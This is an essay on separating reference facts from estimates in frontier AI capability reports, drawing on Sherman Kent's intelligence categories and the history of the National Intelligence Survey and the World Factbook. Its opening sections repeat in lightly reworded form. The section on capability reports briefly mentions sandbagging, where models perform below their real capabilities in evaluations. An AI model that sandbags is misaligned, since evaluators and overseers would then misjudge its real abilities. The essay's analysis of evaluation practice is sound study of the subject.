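# Separating reference facts from forecasts in reports on frontier AI capabilities: the model of basic and estimative intelligence

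## What basic and estimative intelligence are, and what AI capability reports contain

Intelligence services divide their finished written work into three kinds. Basic intelligence is organised, regularly revised reference material on a country or subject, for many users and purposes. It includes facts such as the depth of a harbour, the size of a population or the range of a missile. Current intelligence covers new developments. Estimative intelligence consists of judgements about what is unknown or likely to happen. The standard American examples are the World Factbook, the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Estimates, in that order.

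Reports on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, also contain all of this material, usually mixed together. A single report may include test results, news of a release, a view on whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and a guess at what next year's model will do. Governments and AI companies act on these reports. It is an open question whether they would make better decisions if the reports separated reference facts from judgements, as intelligence services try to do.

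### Kent's division

A county's flood handbook for a riverside town, which gives the height of the banks, the streets that lie below them and the level of every past flood, is basic intelligence. This morning's bulletin, which reports that the water rose 40 centimetres overnight, is current intelligence. The forecaster's view that there is a 70 percent chance of water in the high street by Sunday is an estimate. The forecaster needs both the bank height and the overnight rise, because the rise means little without knowing how high the banks are. On Monday the county adds the peak level to the handbook, whatever the forecast was. If the forecast depended on one badly measured stretch of bank, the county measures it again.

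The division comes from Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who in 1941 joined what became the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's forerunner. The biographical essay *Beacon and Warning* recounts that Kent found almost nothing to work from. After the First World War, the Army and Navy had orders to gather information on foreign countries. By the time Kent arrived, this should have produced hundreds of volumes, but what they had seemed too little to fill one. After the Second World War, he spent a year at the National War College, where he wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. *Back to the Future* (Margolis, 2020) traces the three families of analysis to Kent's 1949 work and notes that by 1951 the CIA had organised its main analytic office the same way, with separate parts for research, current intelligence and national estimates. Basic intelligence is now called "foundational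 analysis".

*The Content of Intelligence*, an undated paper in the CIA's declassified files with the same chapter headings as Kent's book, shows how detailed the wartime handbooks were. The road section of a handbook described surface, width, grades and bridges kilometre by kilometre. A transport officer could use it to work out how fast the heaviest vehicle might travel between two places, and how many could pass before the road broke up. The handbooks turned out to have many uses, by no means all of them military.

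The surveys also had gaps. The officer unloading fighter aircraft at Algiers had very detailed data on the port but didn't know how wide the streets leading out of it were, so he took the wings off the planes. At least one route turned out to be more than wide enough. A reference work, whether a port survey or a table of AI test results, contains answers only to the questions someone thought to ask.

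Description "involves stopping the clock", as the paper's author puts it. Because events continue, current reporting is needed to keep the handbook up to date and give the estimator the latest available starting point. The estimator also needs a specific situation. The author argues that nobody can calculate a country's strength in general, and that the calculation has a point only once the analyst has specified the adversary, the time, the place and the probable means. Making an estimate also reveals which missing facts matter most, so the compilers and reporters know what to look for next.

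### Where the record stops

Estimates can concern the present as well as the future. Kent illustrates this in *Words of Estimative Probability* with a briefing officer who points at a map and makes three statements. The first is that there is a new airfield at that spot, with a runway 10,000 feet long. The second is that it is almost certainly a military airfield. The third is that the owners could easily lengthen the runways, and sooner or later probably will.

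A reconnaissance camera recorded the runway, so the briefer's opening statement about it is as near to indisputable fact as intelligence gets. The claim that the airfield is military rests on circumstantial evidence (the only aircraft on it are military, and the support area resembles those of known bases). Kent reckons this evidence goes about 90 percent of the way to proving the claim. Nobody can know whether the owners will lengthen the runways, because they may not have decided. Only the remark about the future is a forecast, but the remark about the airfield's purpose is also an estimate, because it concerns something already true or false that the briefer doesn't know for certain. Kent defined estimating as "what you do when you do not know", a line Donald Steury quotes in his introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994).

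An estimate also has to convey how sure the analysts are, and Kent learned that words can do this badly. In March 1951 the Board of National Estimates, the CIA body on which he served, issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the chairman of the State Department's planning staff had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. His remedy was a scale on which "probable" stands for about 75 percent, give or take 12, and "almost certain" for about 93 percent, give or take 6. Some colleagues laughed at it, but the analytic standards of US agencies now include a similar scale.

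Kent wanted every National Intelligence Estimate to make clear which parts were certain knowledge and which were reasoned judgement. This means labelling the sentences within a document, whereas keeping a separate reference work means putting facts and judgements in different documents. An organisation could do either without the other.

Neither made the estimates accurate. *Beacon and Warning* describes the predictive record of Kent's office as decidedly mixed. The worst case Steury gives is from September 1962, when the office judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to deploy offensive missiles to Cuba. The missiles were discovered because the CIA's director disregarded his analysts and pressed for reconnaissance flights. So it would be a mistake to expect that separating facts from forecasts will itself improve the forecasts, though it may keep a bad one from being filed as a fact.

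Clearly labelling estimates may make them easier to skip for readers who already prefer facts. When Roger Hilsman questioned policymakers in the 1950s about the intelligence they received, they welcomed the facts but had little enthusiasm for the estimates.

Margolis has a more theoretical objection: the traditional kinds rest on different principles. Timing defines current intelligence, while the type of work defines basic intelligence, so one piece of writing can belong to both. Margolis would sort analysis by the source of its uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of something that people could in theory find out. Aleatory uncertainty comes from the variability of the thing itself. In Kent's airfield example, uncertainty about the airfield's purpose is epistemic, while uncertainty about the future of its runways is largely aleatory. I think this distinction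 suits AI better than the older labels do, because more testing can reduce uncertainty about a model that exists but does much less to reduce it for a model that nobody has trained.

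## What basic and estimative intelligence are, and what AI capability reports contain

Intelligence services divide their finished written work into three kinds. Basic intelligence is organised, regularly revised reference material on a country or subject, such as the depth of a harbour, the size of a population or the range of a missile. It is meant to serve many users and purposes. Current intelligence reports new developments. Estimative intelligence consists of judgements about what is unknown or what is likely to happen. The standard American examples are the World Factbook for basic intelligence, the President's Daily Brief for current intelligence and the National Intelligence Estimates for estimative intelligence.

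Reports on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, also contain all of this material, usually mixed together in one document. A report may include test results, news of a release, a judgement about whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and a forecast of what next year's model will be able to do. Governments and AI companies act on these reports. It is an open question whether they would make better decisions if the reports separated reference facts from judgements, as intelligence services try to do.

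### Kent's division

A county's flood handbook for a riverside town is an example of basic intelligence. It gives the height of the banks, the streets that lie below them and the level of every past flood. This morning's bulletin, which reports that the water rose 40 centimetres overnight, is current intelligence. The forecaster's view that there is a 70 percent chance of water in the high street by Sunday is an estimate. Readers need to know the height of the banks to interpret the 40-centimetre rise, and the forecaster needs both numbers. On Monday the county adds the peak level to the handbook, whatever the forecast was. If the forecast depended on one badly measured stretch of bank, someone measures it again.

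The division comes from Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who in 1941 joined what became the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's forerunner. *Beacon and Warning*, a biographical essay, recounts that Kent found almost nothing to work from. The Army and Navy had orders to gather information on foreign countries after the First World War, which should have produced hundreds of volumes by the time he joined, but what they had seemed too little to fill one. After the Second World War, he wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* during a year at the National War College. Margolis (2020), in *Back to the Future*, traces the three families of analysis to Kent's 1949 work and notes that by 1951 the CIA had organised its analysts the same way, with one office each for research, current intelligence and national estimates. Basic intelligence is now called "foundational analysis".

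*The Content of Intelligence*, an undated paper in the CIA's declassified files with the same chapter headings as Kent's book, shows how detailed wartime handbooks were. The road section of a handbook described the surface, width, grades and bridges kilometre by kilometre. A transport officer could use it to work out how fast the heaviest vehicle could travel from A to B, and how many could pass before the road broke up. The handbooks turned out to have many uses, not all of them military.

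They also had gaps. The officer unloading fighter aircraft at Algiers had very detailed data on the port but didn't know how wide the streets leading out of it were, so he took the wings off the planes. At least one route turned out to be more than wide enough to leave them on. A reference work, including a table of AI test results, covers only the questions someone thought to ask.

Description "involves stopping the clock", as the paper's author puts it, so current reporting is needed to cover what changes afterward. It updates the handbook and gives the estimator the latest available starting point. The estimator also needs a specific situation to assess. The author argues that nobody can calculate a country's strength in general, and that the calculation is useful only once the analyst has specified the adversary, the time, the place and the probable means. Making an estimate also shows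 which missing facts matter most, and the compilers and reporters look for those next.

### Where the record stops

Estimates can concern the present as well as the future. Kent illustrates this in *Words of Estimative Probability* with a briefing officer who points at a map and makes three statements. The first is that there is a new airfield here, with a runway 10,000 feet long. The second is that it is almost certainly a military airfield. The third is that the owners could easily lengthen the runways, and sooner or later they probably will.

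A reconnaissance camera recorded the runway, so its existence is as near to indisputable fact as intelligence gets. The claim that the airfield is military rests on circumstantial evidence, which Kent reckons makes it about 90 percent certain. The only aircraft on the field are military, and the support area resembles those of known bases. Nobody can know whether the runways will be extended, because the owners may not have decided. In his introduction to Kent's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), Donald Steury quotes Kent's definition that estimating "is what you do when you do not know". By that definition, the claim about the airfield's purpose is an estimate too, because the briefer doesn't know for certain whether it is true. Only the remark about the runways' future is a forecast, since the claim about the airfield's purpose is already either true or false.

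An estimate also has to convey how sure its authors are, and Kent found that words can do this badly. In March 1951 the Board of National Estimates, the CIA body on which he served, issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65 percent, but the chairman of the State Department's planning staff took the phrase to mean a considerably lower one. When Kent asked his fellow board members what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all agreed to the wording. He then proposed a scale on which "probable" means about 75 percent, give or take 12, and "almost certain" means about 93 percent, give or take 6. Some colleagues laughed at it, but the analytic standards of US intelligence agencies now include a similar scale.

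Kent wanted every National Intelligence Estimate to make clear which parts were certain knowledge and which were reasoned judgement. An organisation could label the two within a document in this way, keep the facts in a separate reference work, or do both.

Neither ensured that the estimates were correct. *Beacon and Warning* describes the predictive record of Kent's office as decidedly mixed. Steury's worst example is a September 1962 estimate, which argued that the Soviet Union was unlikely to deploy offensive missiles to Cuba. The missiles were discovered because the CIA's director disregarded his analysts and pressed for reconnaissance flights. Separating facts from forecasts is therefore no reason to expect better forecasts, but it may help keep bad ones from being recorded as facts.

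Clearly labelling estimates may make readers more likely to skip them, if they already prefer facts. Roger Hilsman found that preference among policymakers when he questioned them in the 1950s about the intelligence they received.

Margolis objects on more theoretical grounds that the traditional kinds of intelligence rest on different principles. Timing defines current intelligence, while the type of work defines basic intelligence, so one piece of writing can be both. Margolis would sort analysis by its source of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of something that people could in theory find out, and aleatory uncertainty comes from the variability of the thing itself. In Kent's airfield example, uncertainty about the airfield's purpose is epistemic, while uncertainty about the future of its runways is largely aleatory. This distinction probably carries over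 to AI better than the older labels do, because more testing can reduce uncertainty about an existing model but does much less to reduce uncertainty about a model that nobody has trained.

### How AI capability reports come about

Much of the published material on what frontier models can do comes from the companies that build them. Developers usually publish a system card with a major release, which reports tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic use that name, while *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term "model card" for a similar document. Britain also tests models through its AI Security Institute, and the United States does so through CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit research group, run their own tests.

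The readers are just as mixed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that developers and regulators use capability results to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. Organisations considering a system want to know which tasks it can take over. One result can serve all of these readers, and the wartime handbooks were worth compiling because they too could serve many readers at once.

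A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do under stated conditions. Some evaluations are sets of questions that a computer can mark quickly, while others need experts or volunteers and take far longer. A score depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and work that go into drawing out a model's best performance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that testers may give a model less computing power to reason with, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they define "sandbagging" as performance below a model's actual capabilities in an evaluation. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to draw it out, or that the model held back.

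Companies usually decide in advance which abilities would worry them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a policy or law requires extra safeguards or review. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It gives the example of a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

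A test score alone can't show whether a model has crossed a line like that. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to reach a verdict from scores, and each requires an assumption from outside the test. The method that takes the least work is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, the developer infers that it is safe too. This inference assumes that scores on those questions reflect the dangerous ability and that the earlier verdict was right.

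In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill that novices lack and would need to make a weapon, such as laboratory technique, and testers check whether the model can supply it. A reassuring result means little if the experts chose the wrong skill. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a stand-in for the core steps of an attack, with and without the model, and testers compare the success rates. This method doesn't require an assumption about bottlenecks, but its results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real attack.

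The Forum holds that evaluations supply evidence and that drawing conclusions about risk also takes expert judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* states that capability assessments don't measure risk directly, and that developers have little guidance on how to feed the results into a wider model of risk.

### Records and judgements about models

Kent's airfield example applies fairly directly to AI. "This model answered 61 of 100 questions correctly, with web search and one attempt at each, on 3 March" is a record. "This model cannot help a novice make a pathogen" is a judgement, no matter how many tests support it, because it covers all the prompts, tools and users that nobody tried. "Its successor will be able to do so" is a judgement about a model that may not exist yet. A reference baseline for AI would contain records like the first, along with settled findings, all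 dated and sourced. The other two statements are estimates and should come with a probability or a level of confidence.

One verified success shows that a model can do a task, at least under the conditions of the test, but no number of failures proves that it can't. The reassuring statements in a safety report tend to be claims that a model can't do something, so they are mostly estimates, even when they appear beside a table of scores and look like part of it.

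Some wording hides the difference between a fact and an estimate. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That phrase is a judgement about what the tests left open, though it reads like a test result. It also gives no odds, so it fits a 2 percent chance as well as a 60 percent chance. Kent had the same problem with "serious possibility".

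Dates are also important. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. That entry is still usable with its date attached, but without the date, readers would badly underestimate the agents of December 2026.

Records still involve judgement. Someone chose the questions, what counted as a correct answer and when to stop trying. If a report states these choices, another tester can repeat the work or dispute it. Public reports too often leave them out, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists this lack of detail as one reason results are hard to compare across models and over time.

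### An analogy to test

No official AI reporting scheme is known to sort its contents into basic, current and estimative intelligence by name, though one may exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) comes closest and cites the CIA's 2009 primer on analytic techniques, but it is a study of forecasting rather than a scheme for reporting what models can do.

The analogy between intelligence reports and AI capability reports could fail in several ways. A model's score depends partly on the tester's skill, whereas a runway's length is the same whoever photographs it. Reports on models can also date faster than handbooks on terrain, which barely changes between editions, because a leading model can be out of date within months. Finally, AI developers who report on their own models are also selling them, and the compilers of the wartime handbooks had no such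 interest in the harbours they described.

Three episodes from intelligence history and six from AI reporting bear on whether the analogy is useful. The first of the two questions they raise is whether it helps to separate the record from the judgement. It would help if an official could look up the state of the evidence without adopting the author's forecast, and if people could tell after a mistake whether the facts or the reasoning were bad and correct one without reopening the other. The drawbacks are that a reference on such a fast-moving subject takes work to maintain, and that readers may take the facts and ignore the estimate, as Hilsman's policymakers were inclined to do. A separate reference also has to improve on the easier option of labelling judgements clearly within a single report.

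The second question is whether tiered disclosure helps. This means giving different readers different versions of the same information, from restricted to public, as the CIA once did with the Factbook. One reason to restrict AI reports is that a full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could help an attacker. An open version lets outsiders find errors and lets the public see what officials are relying on. But someone who has only the open version can't tell whether material was left out because it was dangerous or because it raised awkward doubts.

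## The National Intelligence Survey and the World Factbook, 1943–2026

For almost 83 years, the US government kept a reference work on foreign countries separate from its news reports and estimates. It began in 1943 as a set of wartime studies, grew into an encyclopedia that the agencies never finished, and ended on 4 February 2026 as a free website. The people who ran it argued over what to include and when to revise it, and anyone compiling a reference baseline for AI would have to make the same decisions.

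### Wartime studies and the Survey

After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, US officials realised that several government offices were compiling basic information on the same countries, with conflicting results. According to the CIA's *A Brief History of The World Factbook*, the Navy and Marines also had to land on Pacific islands about which they had only unconfirmed information, or none. In 1943 the heads of Army intelligence, Naval intelligence and the Office of Strategic Services agreed to pool the work, and a joint board published 34 Joint Army Navy Intelligence Studies (JANIS) between April 1943 and July 1947. Admiral Forrest Sherman, chief of staff for the Pacific Ocean Areas, called JANIS "the indispensable reference work for the shore-based planners".

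The studies were "coordinated", an intelligence term meaning that the agencies agreed on the text before printing. Planners no longer had to choose between an Army figure and a Navy figure for the same harbour, but they also couldn't see that the two services had disagreed.

The CIA took over JANIS in October 1947, and in January 1948 the National Security Council replaced it with the National Intelligence Survey (NIS), a far larger undertaking. The agencies had to start by making better maps and lists of place names, and they planned to cover about 50 aspects of every country in the world, each in its own detailed section. In January 1963, the United States Intelligence Board's *Interim Review of the NIS Program* (1963) still gave the Survey's purpose as supplying all the basic intelligence that the government required. But the Survey had already peaked in 1959, with 60 detailed sections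 on 100 countries, according to the CIA's *National Intelligence Survey Program* (1973). This draft memo admits that the programme never fully achieved its original goals.

In August 1963 the United States Intelligence Board narrowed the scope of the Survey. Its *National Intelligence Survey (NIS) Program* (1963) limited the Survey to the "relatively unchanging" features and resources of a country. Each volume would contain only data that high-level planners needed and that the agencies could keep up to date at reasonable intervals. The second condition excluded even important facts if nobody could keep them current.

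The Board kept a standard outline but treated it as a checklist. Every country got a General Survey, and the committee in charge decided country by country which topics deserved more coverage. Agencies wrote the parts that matched their missions, and the CIA edited and distributed the result. The agencies also collected much more than they printed, and this "reservoir of data" was available for later specialised handbooks. An AI baseline could likewise publish a short entry for each model and keep the full test records.

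### What belongs in a reference work

Joseph Martin's *What Basic Intelligence Seeks To Do* gives the fullest account of the Survey's aims. He wrote it for the CIA's in-house journal, apparently around 1970, after noticing that the journal had published almost nothing on the purpose of basic intelligence. He suspected that his colleagues found the subject dull rather than unimportant.

Martin preferred the term "the reference document" because it emphasises what a user needs. Besides the usual test, that the information serve many users and purposes, he required that editors be able to organise it for easy reference. The main benefit of such a document is saving money. People forget things, so without one reference work for everybody, analysts end up writing one-off papers for half a dozen readers each.

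His running example is an imaginary dictatorship called East Parastatia. The same book serves both an expert who wants to check the ruling general's exact age and a briefing officer who isn't quite sure where the country is and has an hour to brief a US general on an attempted coup there.

Martin proposed judging the book by whether its organisation is systematic, its detail clear and precise, and its scope realistic.

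Martin used "systematic" to mean that the producers provide a continuing service. Readers need to find things quickly, and it helps them to know in advance that the book will be there. He compared the book with the background memo that analysts write when a foreign president visits Washington. The memo may contain the same basic intelligence, often better written. But it soon goes out of print, and because its author arranged it for one occasion, it may barely mention the opposition party that someone needs to look up a year later. Like the memo, a system card may contain excellent reference material, but the developer writes and arranges it for one release.

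His standard for clarity is that a fact or judgement has to get from a specialist's brain into a layman's. Writing that a fellow specialist would certify as "not irrelevant and not untrue" can still fail that standard. A passing reference to declining Communist influence in East Parastatia is useless to a newcomer who has never heard of the pro-Communist regime of the late 1950s. A reader who already knows the country finds "trade and payments difficulties in the mid-1960s" too vague, because he wants to know how serious they were and whether the worst year was 1964 or 1966.

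According to Martin, realism was the most misunderstood criterion. Editors usually ask what an official might want to know before acting, but forget to ask how much of that a particular book can convey, given its length, production time and revision schedule. A reference work can't keep up with the news. An officer briefing on a coup cares about the past three days or three hours, so even a three-week-old book may be out of date for him. Martin thought it more sensible to make the background easy to find and to point the reader to more current publications.

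### Accepted judgements

Martin saw a place in the book for judgements as well as facts. He wrote that the size and equipment of East Parastatia's army mattered less than whether it was loyal to the dictator and whether it leaned towards Moscow or Washington. In a crisis, such judgements became partly a matter for national estimates, but he saw an advantage in being able to look up the agreed view even in quiet times.

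He therefore drew the line between settled and unsettled judgements. A reference work should mostly avoid very recent detail and confine itself to judgements that the intelligence community had generally accepted. He conceded that people sometimes disparage these as "the conventional wisdom", but added that they should be current, and that successive editions shouldn't keep repeating the evaluations of the Stalin era.

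This distinction is more useful for AI than the one between facts and opinions. "Scores on this benchmark rise when the model gets more attempts" is a generalisation, but if nobody who works on the subject disputes it, leaving it out would make the reference worse.

The weak point is who decides that a judgement is settled. Agencies can agree and be wrong, and a judgement looks more solid once it is in the book. Even a count can stay unsettled, as when the CIA and the military disagreed in 1967 over enemy troop numbers in Vietnam. Martin left the choice to "informed human judgment", at least until the producers found better ways to hear from users. I don't think that is enough for a subject as contested as AI. An entry that records an accepted judgement should also record who accepts it and when they last checked, so that a later editor has grounds for removing it.

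### When to revise, and what to cover

Many reference works come out on a fixed schedule. Martin thought this was fine for statistics and lists of officeholders, since most statistics appear once a year anyway. He thought it was wasteful for broader evaluations, because the events that make them out of date happen at irregular intervals. He compared imaginary surveys of Cuba and the Netherlands, both written in late 1958, just before Castro took power in Cuba. The Cuba survey would have been more out of date by mid-1960 than the Netherlands survey by mid-1970.

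Most entries on frontier models would be closer to Cuba. By Martin's rule, an editor would revise an entry when the developer changed the model or a tester found a much better way of drawing out its abilities, and would rarely revise the entry on a model that everyone had stopped using. The rule has two drawbacks that Martin didn't discuss. Somebody has to watch for these events, and a reader who sees an old date can't tell whether nothing has happened since or nobody has checked, unless the editor also prints the date of the last check.

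Martin's argument about coverage is the most original part of the paper. US intelligence had fairly little interest in Cuba and the Belgian Congo until powerful figures there sought Soviet help. Even if estimators foresaw 90 percent of such cases, Martin wrote, the government would still need insurance against the other 10 percent, in the form of a modest amount of information on every part of the world and organised evaluations of every sovereign state. An editor who leaves out the fictional "Contracolonia", on the assumption that its president would never risk Soviet intervention, removes that insurance.

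If the editors choose what to cover by predicting what will matter, the reference work will lack the needed material when the prediction fails. An AI baseline that covered only the models its compilers already thought dangerous would have the same problem. Martin did accept that nobody could expect the editors to prepare for every event, such as a satellite coming down in a remote place.

Because universal coverage is expensive, Martin proposed that the government do less of everything else. American universities had spent two decades researching the non-European world on a massive scale, and he thought the government's work should supplement theirs and help officials get access to it. The government would produce a short survey of every state, including its relationship with the United States, and anybody who wanted official research beyond that would have to show why it was needed. The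 need would be easy to show for the armed forces of hostile powers, where the data are secret and hard to get, but hopeless to show for the economy of Western Europe, which open sources already covered well. Subjects such as the sociology of small African countries fell in between, because the data weren't secret but commercial publishers had little interest in them.

For AI, this suggests that a government should use its testers where it has access or expertise that outsiders lack, rather than have them repeat public benchmarks that others run competently. This division of labor works only while the open sources keep publishing, and Martin didn't say what should happen if they stopped.

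### The end of the Survey

Martin wrote during what he called "a period of growing budgetary austerity", and the Survey was easy to cut for three reasons. Its intended readers didn't read it, its actual readers had little say over its budget, and the agency that paid for most of it wasn't its main user.

The Survey was meant to serve senior officials who made foreign policy and military plans, but according to a CIA memo of April 1973, it had not reached them directly. Its readers were contractors such as RAND and middle- and lower-ranking officials, who used it to prepare briefings for their superiors. A user survey in 1969 had found more use in the field than in Washington, where people had other sources. Embassies used the volumes on countries other than their own, and military readers used the political and economic chapters. People used the Survey to look up what they didn't already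 know, which seems to me to be its purpose. Users praised its accuracy, comprehensiveness and availability, but complained that it had too little detail and no index, and that the chapters on politics and economics went out of date.

The Defense Department used the Survey most, but the CIA bore about 75 percent of the production cost, and the work occupied 121 people in its analytic directorate. The memo warned that if the CIA simply abolished the Survey, each agency would start compiling its own basic intelligence, with duplicated effort and uneven quality, and the government as a whole might not save much. Roughly the same duplication and uneven quality had led to JANIS.

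The CIA ended the Survey anyway. In *Termination of the National Intelligence Survey Program* (1973), CIA director William Colby told the White House that the agency could no longer justify the resources, given a feeling that the Survey contributed comparatively little to high-level readers. The other agencies' representatives on the Survey's committee had refused in July to approve the plan to close it. They argued that the CIA couldn't withdraw on its own, and that if it could, it still had to make sure somebody produced the intelligence. By then the editing division had shrunk from 55 people to fewer than 30 in about five months. The final programme covered Denmark, Spain, Turkey, Czechoslovakia and the Republic of China (Taiwan). About 2,000 titles remained available until stocks ran out.

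The agency kept the cheapest part, a summary volume called the Factbook, on the condition that the Defense and State Departments continued to contribute to it.

### The Factbook's fields and versions

The CIA had created the Factbook in 1962 to summarise and update the Survey once a year. The first edition, that August, was classified, and an unclassified version followed in June 1971. The CIA's own pages disagree on the year of creation, which its *History of the World Factbook* (2020) gives as 1971. The Government Printing Office put the 1975 edition on public sale. In 1981 the CIA renamed the publication The World Factbook, and in June 1997 it went online.

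The CIA's *National Basic Intelligence Factbook* (1979) describes countries under the same standard headings, in the same order: land, water, people, government, economy, communications and defence forces. Its January 1979 entry for Turkey lists 43,767,000 people, 8,253 kilometres of standard-gauge railway and 120 airfields, three of them with runways over 3,660 metres. Many figures have their own dates, including those for steel (1976), national product (1977) and the exchange rate (July 1978), so a reader can see which are older than the entry.

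The entry includes some accepted judgements of the kind Martin had in mind alongside its numbers. It describes Turkey's Communists as having negligible strength and support, and it calls the military, which had forced out a government in 1971, "an influential force in national affairs". Turkey's generals seized power in September 1980, 20 months after the entry. It did not forecast the coup, but it would have given an officer with an hour to prepare a briefing the right background.

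The title page told readers that the new edition superseded that of July 1978 and that they should destroy their copies of the old one. This stopped officials from using old figures by accident, but it would also make it hard to find out later what the government had believed in July 1978. The instruction is a bad model for reports on AI, because anyone who wants to check old forecasts against what people knew at the time will need the old editions.

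The CIA prepared the unclassified Factbook for US officials and designed it around their requirements, according to the 1979 foreword. Outsiders could buy the same book, rather than a simplified edition, or subscribe through the Library of Congress. They did not get the Survey, which had longer political analysis. According to the April 1973 memo, an unclassified Survey would have "very limited value because it could not be frank or critical". Similarly, a CIA paper on public releases states that the agency gave out many reference aids but relatively little finished intelligence.

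The CIA mostly released counts and withheld judgements. The Turkish entry suggests that it could have released more judgements, since calling a country's Communists negligible is fairly frank and the CIA sold that entry to the public. If an AI agency divided its material the same way, the public would get test scores without the testers' interpretation, which is often what outsiders most need to check.

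### East German and Soviet output

The Factbook's best-known mistake is in the 1987 edition, which put West Germany's 1986 output per person $100 below East Germany's. Critics took this as proof that the CIA had been fooled about the strength of Communist economies. A related charge, that such figures were estimates that readers took for facts, is partly right.

Douglas MacEachin, in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, traces the mistake to two analysts in separate divisions who converted output into dollars differently. The East German analyst, working with a contractor, used purchasing power ratios, which compare what money buys in each country. The West German analyst used the market exchange rate for 1985, when the dollar was very strong against the mark. A strong dollar makes foreign output look smaller. For example, output of 30,000 marks per person converts to $15,000 at two marks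 to the dollar, but only $10,000 at three.

That year another CIA reference work, the *Handbook of Economic Statistics*, used one method for both countries and put West Germany 32 percent ahead. Decades earlier, the CIA's *Comparison of the National Products of East and West Germany*, with figures up to 1957, had already described the East's economy as having "lagged badly behind" since the early stages of postwar recovery.

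The East German figure was certainly an estimate, since the contractor's job was to compensate for unreliable data, but labelling it as one wouldn't have prevented the mistaken comparison. Two numbers in the same field of a reference work look comparable, and nobody had made sure that these were. Noting the conversion method beside each figure would have helped more than the word "estimate". The same risk arises when AI baselines list two models' scores side by side and one model had better tools or more attempts.

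The same error appeared in another government reference work, the 1989 *Statistical Abstract of the United States*. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan pointed out in The Washington Post's *The Soviet Economy* (1990) that it showed East German incomes level with West German ones. The 1990 edition put them at less than two-thirds of West German incomes. Moynihan wrote that "nothing actually happened" and that the statistics were catching up with reality. The CIA handbook's 32 percent lead for the West puts the East at about 76 percent of the West's level, so even that figure may have been too high. MacEachin replies that people who argue for a wider gap often confuse output with income, and that output includes unsold goods and military spending, which do little for households.

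Trachtenberg quotes a broader charge from Moynihan, who wrote that for thirty years the intelligence community "systematically misinformed successive Presidents" about the size and growth of the Soviet economy. This dispute was mainly about the CIA's economic papers rather than the Factbook, and much of it concerned one ratio.

CIA analysts compared Soviet and American output in rubles and again in dollars, and the two results could differ by more than 25 percentage points. In a March 1989 paper, the analysts combined the results into a geometric mean (the square root of their product) and wrote that Soviet output had at one time reached nearly 60 percent of the American level. Ratios of 48 and 74 percent, for example, would give about 60 percent, but a reader who saw only the combined figure could not tell how far apart the two results were. GAO's *Soviet Economy* (1991), a review by Congress's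 audit office, recommended that the CIA publish a range and explain how it had calculated it. The office later closed the recommendation as not implemented because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

MacEachin concedes that the analysts' caveats "all too often were lost on many readers". He also insists that the paper with the 60 percent figure was a long description of an economy in a disastrous state, and that the CIA's classified and unclassified reports had agreed on the decline for 15 years. MacEachin ran the CIA's Soviet analysis from 1984 to 1989, so he is defending his own office. But a panel of outside economists that reported to the House intelligence committee in 1991 also found the reports consistent. The panel could not see how anyone who had read the public reports could think the Soviet economy was booming.

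The charge is mostly right about the Soviet ratio. The ratio was an estimate with a wide range, but many people remembered the number without the text around it. Secrecy wasn't the cause, since the open reports contained the same account as the closed ones. The Factbook's compilers could mark estimates at least by about 1990, when the CIA edition's list of abbreviations included "est". But the abbreviation doesn't show whether the true figure might be off by 5 percent or 25. A reference work that prints an estimate should put the range in the same cell as the number.

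### What users lost in 2026

The CIA closed the Factbook on 4 February 2026 and gave no reason. Associated Press (2026) noted that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, had earlier vowed to end programmes that didn't advance its core missions, and that the White House had moved to cut staff. Either could explain the decision, but the agency has confirmed neither. Wark reports in *The Factbook is gone* that a former CIA official who had worked on the book wasn't sorry to see it go, because the work was boring and getting a fact wrong was risky.

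Readers had no warning that the Factbook would close. Kaur (2026), in *CIA terminates World Factbook, overthrowing reference regime*, describes a class of sixth-graders in Oklahoma City who were comparing the economies of Honduras, El Salvador and Nicaragua when they found a farewell page in place of the list of countries. Their teacher finished the lesson with the Internet Archive. Library staff in Boston had considered the Factbook the best single source for population statistics, and one librarian there wondered how well anyone could now get data on the poorest countries. Martin had wanted the government to cover these countries because nobody else would. A teacher in Texas had liked using the Factbook because nobody could accuse him of having an agenda.

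CNN's research desk had recently cancelled subscriptions to other databases because the Factbook contained similar information. When its director looked for a replacement, she tried Britannica's World Data and found that Britannica also used the Factbook as a source, so the two were not fully independent. Wark, looking for details of an African railway, found company material, a European Union study, Wikipedia, an AI summary and a declassified CIA report from 1985, but not the basic facts.

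Much of the underlying information is still public, because the Factbook drew on open sources. Readers lost the regular work of collecting it, checking it and putting it in the same order for every country. The programmer Simon Willison has put the available data back online, but his copy's most recent material dates from 2020. Readers of official AI evaluations face the same dependence on a single publisher now that CAISI's reports have halted. An AI baseline would be safer if outside libraries held a complete copy of each edition from the day it came out.

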